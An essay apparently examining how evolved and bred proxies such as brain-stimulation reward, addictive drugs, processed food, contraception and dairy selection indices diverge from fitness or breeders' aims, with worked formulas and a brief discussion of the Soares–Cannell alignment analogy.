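An experimenter can also leave out the misleading object and stimulate the brain directly. James Olds discovered this partly by luck. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he was giving a rat brief electric shocks through an electrode in its brain as it explored an open space, and noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last one. Olds and Milner then showed, in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), that rats would work for such shocks alone.

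*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes later experiments in which a rat could press a pedal to send current to its brain for at most half a second. To get more, it had to let go and press again. With the current off, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay under the only opening they could look out of, and then five times an hour or less. With the current on, they pressed at least 200 times an hour if the electrode was in a rewarding place. Rates of 5,000 an hour were common when the electrode was at the back of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps control hunger and sex. The highest rates, up to 7,000 an hour, came from electrodes in part of the midbrain.

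To test whether the rats were pressing out of some compulsion that the small box produced, Olds had hungry rats run a maze for the brain stimulation. Their first run of the day took more than 100 seconds on average on the first day but only 12 by the fourth, even though they had not yet received any stimulation that day. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that gave increasingly painful shocks to their feet. They tolerated far more pain to reach the stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food tolerated to reach a meal.

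One rat, with its electrode in the hypothalamus, pressed a pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. But a rat with an electrode further forward, in the septal area, seemed to reach a point where it had had enough. It pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the pedal for only one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours. Eating reduces hunger, which normally stops an animal from eating too much, but stimulation in the hypothalamus apparently produced the reward without reducing the desire for more. AI researchers call the equivalent in machines "wireheading".

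### Wanting and liking

These rats may not have been in ecstasy. In a review of the field, *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Redish (2021) notes that when researchers stimulated the brains of human patients, the sites patients most wanted to stimulate again were not always those they found most pleasant.

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson separated wanting a reward from liking it in rats. A rat's face shows whether it enjoys a taste or finds it disgusting. Altering the level of dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, changed how strongly a reward drew the rats but not their facial expressions. Altering the brain's opioid signals did change the expressions. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine makes an animal want a reward but doesn't make the animal like it.

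The "liking" in Samuelson and Swinkels' model is a push towards an act, so it is closer to wanting in this sense. If wanting and enjoyment can separate, a proxy can fail in two ways. An animal may enjoy something that doesn't help its descendants, such as saccharin. It may also pursue something it no longer enjoys, so that its behaviour serves neither its genes nor its pleasure. For example, long-term drug users often say they keep taking a drug that they value little.

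### Why a drug's value might never stop rising

Animals learn what to want partly from prediction errors, the differences between the value they expected and the value they got. Redish illustrates this with a soda machine. If you pay for one can and get two, you will be keener to use the machine again, and if you get none, you will be less keen. If you get the one you expected, you may enjoy it just as much as before, but you have nothing to learn. Dopamine cells follow much the same pattern, firing in a burst when a reward is unexpected but not when a cue has already signaled it.

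Many drugs raise dopamine chemically, however well the animal has predicted them. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, built a model of addiction on this fact in 2004. When an agent moves from situation k (say, facing a lever) to situation l (receiving the drug), its prediction error is

δ = max{ γ^d [R(l) + V(l)] − V(k) + D(l), D(l) }

and it then updates the value of the earlier situation:

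V(k) ← V(k) + ηδ

R is the ordinary reward, V is the learned value of a situation, and η sets how fast the agent learns. The factor γ^d, with γ between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive after a delay d. D is the dopamine surge that the drug causes chemically. If D is zero, as it is for food, the model uses the standard learning rule, in which the error is the reward plus the value of what follows, minus what the agent expected.

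To see what D does, suppose that pressing a lever brings a reward immediately and nothing of value follows, so γ^d is 1 and V(l) is 0. The ordinary reward is 10 for both food and the drug, the surge is 2, and the agent corrects half of each error.

| Press | Error, food | Value of food lever | Error, drug | Value of drug lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 6 | 9 |
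| 3 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 9.38 | 2 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 9.69 | 2 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 9.99 | 2 | 17.5 |

The value of the food lever approaches 10, and learning nearly stops. From the fifth press onwards, the value of the drug lever rises by 1 with every dose, reaching 107.5 after 100 doses, although the ordinary reward is still 10.

The endless rise depends on the "max" in the formula, which keeps the error from falling below D. This amounts to assuming that no expectation, however high, can cancel the drug's surge. Without the "max", the fourth error would be 10 − 10.5 + 2 = 1.5, and the value would settle at 12. The agent would still overrate the drug, but by a fixed amount.

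In Redish's simulations, the ordinary reward was 1 and the drug's dopamine surge only 0.025. Agents became more likely to choose the drug as they gained experience, though a large enough alternative could still make them switch. When rewards were made harder to obtain, drug use fell only about half as steeply as use of natural rewards. Redish thought it highly unlikely that the drug's value grows without limit in a real brain, because the brain adapts to repeated doses. When he made dopamine 1% less effective after each dose, the values stayed finite and the agents behaved much as before.

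### The blocking tests

The model makes an unusual prediction about an effect called blocking. Once a rat has learned that a tone means food, it learns little about a light that comes on with the tone before each meal, because the tone already predicts the food and leaves no error to learn from. If the reward is instead a drug that always causes a positive error, the rat should learn about the light anyway.

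Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found ordinary blocking. In 2010 Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Redish's model predicts that the remaining lever would keep gaining value, since even a small dose adds some, but the rats' behaviour did not fit this prediction. Both results were serious failures for the model, because Redish had based it on assumptions about cocaine.

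In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* (2014), Jaffe, Pham and colleagues suspected that cocaine was the wrong drug to test, because it keeps dopamine from being cleared away but reduces the firing of dopamine cells, while nicotine strengthens their bursts. They trained 134 rats with food or nicotine, then measured how much the rats would press a lever to see the second cue. With food, rats that had learned nothing useful from the first cue made 69% of their presses on that lever, compared with 59% for rats whose first cue already predicted the food, which shows that the first cue had blocked learning about the second. With nicotine, the figures were 55% and 57%, so there was no sign of blocking.

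But a rat pressing at random would score 50%, and neither nicotine group clearly did better than that. If the rats barely learned about the second cue, the experiment can't show whether the first cue blocked that learning. The best evidence for the model comes from the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. These rats scored 74% on the second cue. Redish later described this study as showing normal blocking in most rats and none in the high responders, "exactly as predicted". That overstates the support for the model, because the main comparison found no blocking with nicotine and there were only seven high responders.

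Better evidence supports the underlying mechanism. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) used light to make dopamine cells fire just as rats received a reward. Even in a blocking experiment, this was enough to make the rats seek the reward more when they met the cue, and the effect lasted. An artificial burst of dopamine can therefore teach an animal to seek a reward more when the reward itself has not improved. How closely each drug imitates such a burst remains uncertain.

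*Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2013) amended the model to allow blocking. It assumes that the brain values an action at several levels, from an abstract plan down to particular movements, and that each level learns partly from the one above. The drug adds a fixed amount at each step down. The values then settle, leaving no error, so the animal learns nothing from a new cue.

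This also explains how people can keep doing what they think is a mistake. In the simulations, a reward of 10 came with a punishment of 16. If the reward is food, the action's value eventually reaches −6 at every level and the agent stops. If the reward is a drug that adds 4 at each step down, and drug-taking has a value of −6 at the most abstract level, its value at the next three levels is −2, 2 and 6. The person judges that the drug does more harm than good but is still inclined by habit to take it. Early in drug use, the abstract levels control behaviour, so punishment can deter the person. After long practice, the lower levels control it, and the person can keep taking the drug despite the punishment.

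*Disordered gambling* objects that Redish's 2004 model implies that only drugs can be addictive, because a slot machine puts no chemical into the brain. Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) had by then moved to a broader view in *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*. In this view, people can become addicted because of a surge of dopamine, or because they form habits too fast, care too little about the future or hold false beliefs about what a drug will do. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* proposes a single mechanism for both drugs and gambling. Somebody who has always given in to temptation learns to predict the reward as though giving in were certain. When they start to resist, that prediction no longer matches their behavior, and every lapse produces a large positive prediction error.

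### Most people who try a drug do not become addicted

Most Americans who try tobacco, heroin, cocaine or alcohol don't become dependent on it. Anthony, Warner and Kessler estimated in 1994, from a survey, that 32% of those who had ever used tobacco had at some point become dependent on it, compared with 23% for heroin, 17% for cocaine and 15% for alcohol. William James quoted an alcoholic who said that he would walk in front of a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. That isn't typical of people who use drugs, and *Addiction between compulsion and choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2014) notes that James may have made the quotation up.

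Rats vary in the same way. *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* describes a test in which 20% of rats that had taken cocaine for 100 days kept working for it even when this brought a foot shock. These rats also kept trying when a signal indicated that no cocaine was available, and they worked harder for each dose. No such group appeared after only 40 days. *Pavlovian to Instrumental Transfer Responses Do Not Correlate With Addiction-Like Behavior* reports a later experiment in which 7 of 48 rats met all three of these criteria.

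Most rats will give up cocaine for something sweet. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* found that rats preferred water with saccharin to cocaine, although cocaine raises dopamine far more. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* also reports that cocaine ranks low for the large majority of rats. A minority do choose the drug. In *The Development of a Preference for Cocaine over Food Identifies Individual Rats*, Perry, Westenbroek and Becker (2013) used a preference for cocaine over food pellets to identify the rats that behaved like addicts.

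These results show that a drug does not capture the reward system of everyone who takes it. They also count against any model in which dopamine alone sets a drug's value. Redish suggests that rats use one decision system to choose between two levers and another to work for a single reward, so a drug may distort one system and leave the other largely intact. In *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, Manu (2025) argues for giving people's circumstances more weight in these models.

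The objection is weaker against the general claim about proxies. An animal has many evolved drives, and when one pushes it towards an exaggerated reward, the others usually limit the pursuit. The difference between 40 and 100 days suggests that this limit weakens with long exposure, and it presumably also weakens when few other rewards are available. The rats that turned down cocaine chose saccharin, which contains no energy, so their choice did not benefit them either.

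### Food that is easy to overeat

Food affects far more people than drugs do, though usually less dramatically. *The evolution of personality disorders* notes that an inherited craving for fat and carbohydrates now leads people to fast food and pastries. But we can't tell from this how much of modern overeating comes from the food itself, because poverty, advertising and desk jobs could all contribute.

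In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health compared ultra-processed meals, made largely from industrial ingredients, with minimally processed ones. Twenty adults lived in a hospital ward for four weeks and ate each diet for two weeks, in random order. The meals offered on the two diets matched in calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much as they wanted. They ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, whereas they lost 0.9 kg on the minimally processed one.

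The participants did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant. This fits the distinction between wanting and liking, but there are simpler explanations. People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food had more calories per gram, so they may have consumed many calories before they felt full. If so, the diet worked more like the hypothalamic electrode than the giant egg, because it bypassed the signal that normally makes an animal stop.

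A longer trial found a smaller effect. In 2025 Samuel Dicken and colleagues delivered food to the homes of 55 adults in England, who followed each diet for eight weeks. Both diets met the British government's guidelines for healthy eating. People lost about 2% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1% on ultra-processed food. Following the guidelines seems to have removed much of the harm of ultra-processed food, which suggests that the harm comes from what manufacturers usually put into it and how easy they make it to eat.

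Neither trial measured anything that natural selection acts on directly. An extra kilogram may damage somebody's health at 60 without reducing how many children they have, and selection acts only weakly against harm that comes so late. These trials therefore show appetite diverging from health, which is what most people care about. Testing whether it also diverges from inclusive fitness would require data on births.

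## Did contraception put human behaviour at odds with natural selection?

Contraception changes the number of births directly, so it is a better test than diet of whether evolved drives still serve inclusive fitness. For most of human history, people who had regular sex usually had children, so a desire for sex and an urge to care for babies were enough to produce descendants without anyone having to want descendants as such. Contraception cuts the link between sex and birth but leaves the desire for sex intact. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists this explanation of small families as "adaptive lag". On this account, people's minds never evolved to choose the best family size because until recently they had little need to.

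Contraception explains how people can have small families, but not why they want them. A couple with access to contraception could still have eight children if they wanted eight. Small families also don't necessarily go against selection, since two well-provided children might eventually leave more descendants than six poor ones.

### Sex and status without offspring

In many past societies, rich and powerful men had more wives or mistresses than other men, and so more children. *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?* (Kanazawa, 2003) cites a count of at least 1,042 children for Moulay Ismail, an emperor of Morocco. In industrial countries, this link between status and number of children has mostly disappeared.

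Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, proposed that status still brings men more sex and that contraception keeps the sex from producing children. He surveyed French-speaking Quebecers and estimated how many conceptions each man's sex life would have led to without contraception. For each partner the estimate is

chance of conception = 1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance that a single act leads to conception and k is the number of acts with that partner. The sum over all partners is the man's number of potential conceptions. If p is 3%, a hundred acts with one partner give 0.95 of a conception, while ten acts with each of ten partners give 2.6, because a woman who is already pregnant can't conceive again.

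After Pérusse allowed for age, a man's status did not correlate with how many children he had, but it had a correlation of 0.16 with his potential conceptions. Among unmarried men in their thirties, the correlation was 0.63. But the survey covered only 433 people, found through the acquaintances of students, and some subgroups had as few as eight members. Kanazawa repeated the test on 3,181 men from a representative American survey and again found that men with higher incomes had more partners and more frequent sex. The effect was weak, however, since income, age, race, marriage and religion together explained only 4% of the variation in the number of partners.

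Both researchers conclude that high-status men would still have more children if contraception didn't exist. This assumes that people would have had the same sex with the same partners without it, which seems unlikely when sex could so easily have led to a child. The link between status and number of children has also started to return in some places. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Anticipated demographic collapse scatters development maps* cites a 2022 paper by Matthias Doepke and colleagues, who found that the tendency of richer people to have fewer children had weakened in advanced countries and in some cases reversed. Contraception is at least as easy to get in those countries as it was in 1993, so it can't be the only reason the link disappeared.

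### Why birth rates fell

The average woman now has 2.25 children, down from 3.31 in 1990, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself where few children die. More than two-thirds of people live in countries below this level, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?* The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think humanity as a whole is probably below replacement for the first time in its history, according to the abstract of their paper in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They put the global replacement rate at about 2.20 because more children die in poor countries, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026).

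Modern contraception can't have started the decline. Families in most of Europe began to shrink in the second half of the 19th century, according to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, and the pill did not go on sale until 1960. Couples relied largely on withdrawal and abstinence, which were old methods, so presumably they had become keener to avoid another birth.

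Researchers have suggested many reasons why birth rates fell. Vogl's review of the debate lists falling child mortality, the spread of new ideas, social and economic change, and access to family planning. Parents who expect every child to survive don't need six births to raise three adults. Children who go to school also cost their parents money without bringing in any income. *Current global status of male reproductive health* adds the price of housing and the years people now spend on education and careers before starting a family.

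None of these explanations fits the evidence very well on its own. *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* (2025) found that countries with more schooling, higher incomes and lower mortality have fewer births, as the usual theories predict. But over the past 60 years, fertility did not fall much more in the countries that improved most on these measures than in the others. The paper attributes part of the difference to marriage and inheritance customs and the spread of cultural norms. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick likewise find that no common explanation accounts for the latest falls, which have been greatest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. Of the 236 countries they studied, 219 have a downward trend of their own, and none of these trends is levelling off. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child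 and easier to have none.

Contraception makes it much easier for people to have fewer children if they wish, and that wish may come partly from other evolved drives. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan argues that people evolved to seek wealth and status for themselves and their children, and to limit family size when necessary to get them. This worked when richer children were more likely to survive and have children of their own. Now nearly all children in rich countries survive, and few people are too poor to reproduce, so parents can spend more on each child without gaining any grandchildren. If Kaplan is right, status and parental care are also proxies that have diverged from fitness, and they give people a reason to use contraception.

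### Do small families pay off in later generations?

Other researchers think small families may increase fitness in the long run. Parents with two children can give each of them more money and schooling than parents with six. If this advantage passes down the generations, they might eventually have more descendants. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* notes that many evolutionary demographers have made this argument.

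*The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation* (2014) used genealogies of nearly half a million people in early Quebec, from the 16th to the 18th century. It used the time between a couple's wedding and their first birth, which is partly a matter of luck, to measure how easily they conceived. Couples who conceived more easily had more children, but those in the middle of the range had the most descendants in the long run.

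In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested the idea in a rich modern country. They began with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, who had an average of 1.7 children. They used Swedish registers to trace these people's descendants to the end of 2009, by which time nearly all the grandchildren and many great-grandchildren had been born.

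They gave each of the original people a fitness score, an estimate of how many more times living descendants would pass on that person's genes. For each descendant, they worked out how many further children somebody of that age and sex, with that many children already, could expect. They then multiplied this by the share of the original person's genes that the descendant carried, which is a half for children, a quarter for grandchildren and an eighth for great-grandchildren. Suppose a woman's children are all past childbearing, her four grandchildren can each expect one more child, and her two great-grandchildren can each expect 1.8. Her score is

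4 × ¼ × 1 + 2 × ⅛ × 1.8 = 1.45

Growing up in a small family brought advantages in school and at work. People whose parents had one or two children got school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher than those whose parents had seven or more. Their family incomes were 0.21 standard deviations higher, and they were much more likely to go to university. These benefits were largest in families already well off. They shrank over time but still reached the parents' great-grandchildren.

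They did not lead to more descendants. Grandchildren and great-grandchildren from the smaller families were no more likely to survive to 16 or to marry by 40, and they had no more children. Among the original 13,672, each additional child raised the fitness score by about the same amount, even in the largest families. The number of children a person had accounted for 71% of the variation in the scores.

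Part of this correlation is automatic, because anyone with more children starts with more descendants. But if large families had seriously harmed later generations, the largest would have gained little or nothing from each extra child. There could still be some hidden harm. Family size wasn't assigned at random, and the Swedes who were healthy or lucky enough to have many children may have passed those advantages on to them. Sweden's welfare state probably helped large families too. The score also leaves out any help people gave to their nieces and nephews, which is part of inclusive fitness. Even so, the hidden harm would have to be very large for 1.7 children to have been the best number.

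Having small families therefore seems to have given these people fewer descendants, but of higher status. A couple who stopped at two children to give both a better start usually achieved what they wanted, but they passed on fewer genes than they could have.

### Is selection pushing birth rates back up?

If people with many children leave more descendants, and those descendants take after them, family size should eventually rise again. Animal breeders have an equation for this kind of change:

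R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is how far the parents' average for a trait exceeds the population average, counting each parent once per child. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences. R is the expected change in the trait's average after one generation.

Suppose four women have 0, 1, 2 and 3 children, an average of 1.5. Of the six children, three come from the three-child family, two from the two-child family and one from the one-child family. The average child therefore comes from a family with (3 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1) / 6, or 2.33, children, and S is 2.33 − 1.5, or 0.83. If h² is 0.3, R is 0.3 × 0.83, or 0.25, so the next generation should have an average of 1.75 children.

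*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) collects the evidence that family size is heritable. In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher reported that a woman had, on average, 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had. He concluded that heritability was about 0.4. Later studies of twins and families mostly gave estimates between 0.2 and 0.4.

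In Danish twins, the heritability of fertility was close to zero for women before family sizes began to fall, and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during the decline. When almost everybody has as many children as they can, genes that affect how much a person wants children make little difference to how many they have, but those genes matter a good deal once people can choose. Contraception may therefore have allowed selection to act on the desire for children.

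DNA studies tend to give lower figures. In 2015 Felix Tropf and colleagues compared unrelated women and estimated that common genetic variants explained about 10% of the variation in their number of children. Such studies miss rare variants, so the true figure is probably higher. In 2023 Iain Mathieson and colleagues used data from 785,604 people of European ancestry and found 43 places in the genome linked to childlessness or the number of children. Several relate to puberty, sex hormones or the menopause, so they may affect people's ability to have children as much as their wish to have them.

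Swedish military records suggest that men with higher intelligence scores tend to have more children. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compared brothers and found that those with the lowest scores on the army's tests had 0.58 fewer children than those with an IQ of 100, while those with the highest scores had 0.14 more. For men, this is evidence against what people sometimes assume, that selection now favours the careless or less intelligent because they might use contraception less reliably.

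Collins and Page put a heritability of 0.3 into the method that the United Nations uses to project births. They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for random counts. With that distribution, the average child always comes from a family with exactly one child more than the average woman has. S is therefore 1 and R is 0.3, whatever the current birth rate, so fertility rises by 0.3 children in every generation once a country has completed its decline. By the end of the century this makes a large difference:

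| Region | Births per woman in 2095–2100, UN method | With heritability |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |

They projected a world population of 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, and put the chance that the population would stop growing this century at less than 5%.

Forecasts of a rebound have done badly so far. An earlier paper, *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012), proposed that a recent rise in rich countries' birth rates was the start of a broad recovery, but birth rates have mostly fallen since. The United Nations now expects 10.2 billion people in 2100 (United Nations, 2024), more than a billion below the figure that Collins and Page started from. Social change has thus lowered the forecast by about as much as Collins and Page expected heredity to raise it. In a comment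 on the blog Overcoming Bias, one of the two said it was a fair question whether fertility would return to replacement level at all, and described heritability as a force acting against the decline.

Culture can keep overriding that force. *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models people who pick up lifestyles from their parents and from others around them. If a single low-fertility lifestyle appears, birth rates fall as it spreads, then recover as people who still prefer large families become more common. If new low-fertility lifestyles keep arriving, birth rates can stay low. The resemblance between parents' and children's family sizes can also weaken. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France it halved between women born just before 1930 and the generation of the 1960s, although most studies of other rich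 countries found it stable or growing.

In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) argue more directly against the rebound. A group can have more children than its neighbours and still have too few to replace itself, and family size is falling even in groups where it is high. It fell in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined, and in all 16 groups of Indian women they defined by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but family size in both groups fell by about 20% between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

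High-fertility families also have to keep their children in the fold. Let F be the number of daughters that a woman in such a family has, and p the chance that a daughter will follow her mother's example. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

p × F < 1

If high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, and each daughter has an 80% chance of also having a large family, then each woman has on average only 0.96 daughters who do so. Arenberg and colleagues then assume that low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, and that a quarter of those daughters switch to large families. The population still shrinks, by about 1.3% a generation in the long run.

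This shows that a rebound isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't rule one out. If some families are better than others at passing on a desire for children, their members will become more common and p will rise, but this could take a long time. Milot (2011) looked for a genetic response to selection in a French-Canadian island community and notes that such responses are hard to detect even where selection is strong. A human generation lasts nearly 30 years, and the world's birth rate fell by almost a third between 1990 and 2024, in little more than one generation.

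### Eight billion people and a declining birth rate

Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, has used contraception to argue that people don't pursue genetic fitness. He argues that once humans were clever enough to reason about their genes, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the genes' sake. He also proposes a thought experiment in which someone offers to kill you and rearrange your atoms into a machine that will spread your genes as effectively as possible. If you wanted genetic fitness most, he argues, you would accept at once.

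Jacob Cannell replied in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans should be judged by their evolutionary success, which he estimates is more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, we would expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that died out, and we find none. The absence of ruins is weak evidence, because humans are the only species known to have built cities, and they had to survive to look for ruins. Cannell acknowledges this bias but thinks the absence still counts as evidence.

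His critics answered that natural selection has nothing to do with population size. A gene spreads when it becomes more common relative to its rivals, even if the whole species suffers. One critic, who writes as TekhneMakre, described a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others but makes everybody in the species reproduce slightly less. Suppose half the population carries the gene, which lowers everybody's reproduction to 95% of the replacement rate but gives carriers 2% more offspring than the rest. Carriers then reproduce at 96.9% of the replacement rate and the rest at 95%. The population shrinks, but the gene's share rises from 50% to 50.5% in one generation. Its share can keep rising until every individual carries it or the species dies out.

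Another commenter objected that a measure can't capture what evolution favours if a gene can win on it by wiping out its own species. Cannell answered that such a gene could fail in the long run by being too successful, because species and local groups also compete, and this competition favours those with defences against the gene. That does happen, but TekhneMakre replied that most selection is between genes within a species, which is also the kind people usually mean when they say that humans depart from evolution's "aim". TekhneMakre conceded that selection comes closer to favouring larger numbers while a species still has room to grow, as humans did for much of their history.

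The size of the human population supports Cannell's claim that intelligence has not been a disaster for the species. The population was 8.2 billion in 2024, and the United Nations expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. Under either forecast, humans will outnumber the other apes for a very long time. But the population grew this large mainly because fewer people died young, and contraception is now helping to slow that growth, so population size is poor evidence that people's choices about contraception serve their genes.

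Relative frequency can't show that humanity as a whole has failed, because the shares of all the competing versions of a gene always add up to 100%. If every couple on Earth went from six children to two, the population would eventually shrink, but no version would have to become less common relative to the others. The critics can still use relative frequency to argue that an individual who has two children but could have raised five gives up a larger share of the next generation. The Swedish study supports them, since each extra child there added to a person's long-run fitness.

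We can't infer what people want from either measure. Bacteria multiply enormously without wanting anything, so a human population of eight billion is no evidence that people value their genetic fitness. Soares's argument is about motives, and it seems to be right.

Cannell's one reply on motives is that some people, such as the old nobility with their talk of bloodlines, appear to want descendants for their own sake, and that if everyone else stopped having children, genes that encourage this wish would spread. Collins and Page cite studies that give this some support, with heritabilities of 0.24 to 0.76 for how many children Americans want, think ideal or expect to have. Selection may therefore be strengthening the desire for children now that the desire for sex no longer reliably produces them. But an adopted child can satisfy the desire for children, so it isn't the same as wanting to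 spread one's genes.

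## What happens when people choose what selection rewards?

Unlike natural selection, a breeder has an aim and can state it exactly. A dairy farmer wants cows that give plenty of milk, stay healthy and calve regularly. She selects which animals become parents, but she can select only on the traits she records. If she records only milk yield, the next generation will give more milk, but its health and fertility may also change.

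### How one trait drags another

The breeder's equation deals with one trait at a time, so the response it predicts lines up perfectly with the direction of selection, as Svensson (2023) notes. But traits share genes. One gene may affect both milk and fertility, or a gene for milk may sit close to a gene for fertility on the same chromosome, so that calves usually inherit the two together. Selecting on a measured trait X therefore also changes an unmeasured trait Y. Geneticists call this the correlated response:

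CR = i × h_X × h_Y × r × σ_Y

Here i is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents exceed the average in X. The two h terms are the square roots of the traits' heritabilities, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y. The genetic correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the genes that raise X also raise Y. If r is negative, Y falls as X rises.

Suppose a breeder selects cows on the protein in their milk, but what she wants is a herd that also gets pregnant easily. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites a heritability of 0.04 for a common American measure of fertility, and a genetic correlation of −0.18 between that measure and protein. Let the heritability of protein be 0.3 and let the chosen parents be one standard deviation above average. Protein then rises by 0.3 standard deviations in a generation, while fertility changes by

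1 × 0.55 × 0.2 × (−0.18) = −0.02 standard deviations

No farmer would notice a change this small. After ten generations at the same rate, protein has risen by 3 standard deviations and fertility has fallen by 0.2.

### Milk and fertility in Holstein cows

American Holsteins followed this pattern between 1964 and 2004. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that annual milk yield per cow rose by 79% over that period, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg. The cows of 2004 also took about 30 days longer to conceive than those of 1964.

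Selection must have caused most of the change in milk and fertility, though changes in feeding or housing could also have affected them. Starting in 1964, the University of Minnesota kept one group of Holsteins without selection, alongside a group it selected for milk under the same management. Milk and fertility didn't change in the unselected group, while the selected group followed the national trends.

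Ma and colleagues then found 234 regions of the genome that showed signs of selection, and 125 of these contained or lay near genes known to affect fertility. In those 125 regions, variants that raised milk yield tended to lower pregnancy rates, and this tendency was stronger than across the genome as a whole. Veterinary costs for the selected cows also rose, and Ma and colleagues suspect that selection for milk weakened the cows' immune systems.

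Breeders ignored fertility because they could raise yields faster by selecting on milk alone, and they thought better management would make up for any loss of fertility. *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* describes the belief about management as untrue in hindsight. Nobody in the United States published genetic evaluations of fertility until 2003.

The usual remedy is a selection index, a weighted sum of several traits. Suppose bull A's daughters are 2 units above average for milk and 1 below for fertility, while bull B's are 1.5 above for milk and 0.5 above for fertility. A breeder who looks only at milk picks A. If she gives fertility half the weight of milk, A scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and B scores 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so she picks B.

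Denmark, Finland and Sweden have included fertility in their breeding index since 1994, and the genetic merit of their Holstein bulls for fertility has since risen, according to *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population*. American pregnancy rates have risen since about 2000, but *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that the observed rate improved more than the genetic one. Better management, including insemination on a fixed schedule, accounts for part of the improvement. The index reversed the decline, but the cows have probably regained only some of the genetic fertility they lost.

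Fertility can recover further because selection had not used up the genetic variation. Ma and colleagues found no gene variant that selection had made universal. In herds that treated all cows alike, first-time mothers in the top quarter for genetic fertility became pregnant 30 days sooner than those in the bottom quarter, a difference as large as the average delay that built up over the forty years.

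The new measure is also a proxy. The American index uses the "daughter pregnancy rate", the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period. *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes* lists several ways a cow can score well. She may ovulate sooner after calving or be better able to carry a pregnancy, but she may also simply show stronger signs of heat, so that staff notice and inseminate her earlier. Stronger signs help on a farm where staff watch for heat, but do little on one that inseminates on a fixed schedule.

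### Hens that do well alone

With cows, the breeders measured the wrong trait. Egg producers measured the right one, eggs, but in the wrong place. Hens on farms share cages, and some peck their cagemates to death. A hen's total effect on egg production therefore includes what she does to the others. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, write it as

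total breeding value = A_D + (n − 1) × A_S

where A_D is the effect of a hen's genes on her own laying, A_S is their effect on each cagemate, and n is the number of hens in the cage.

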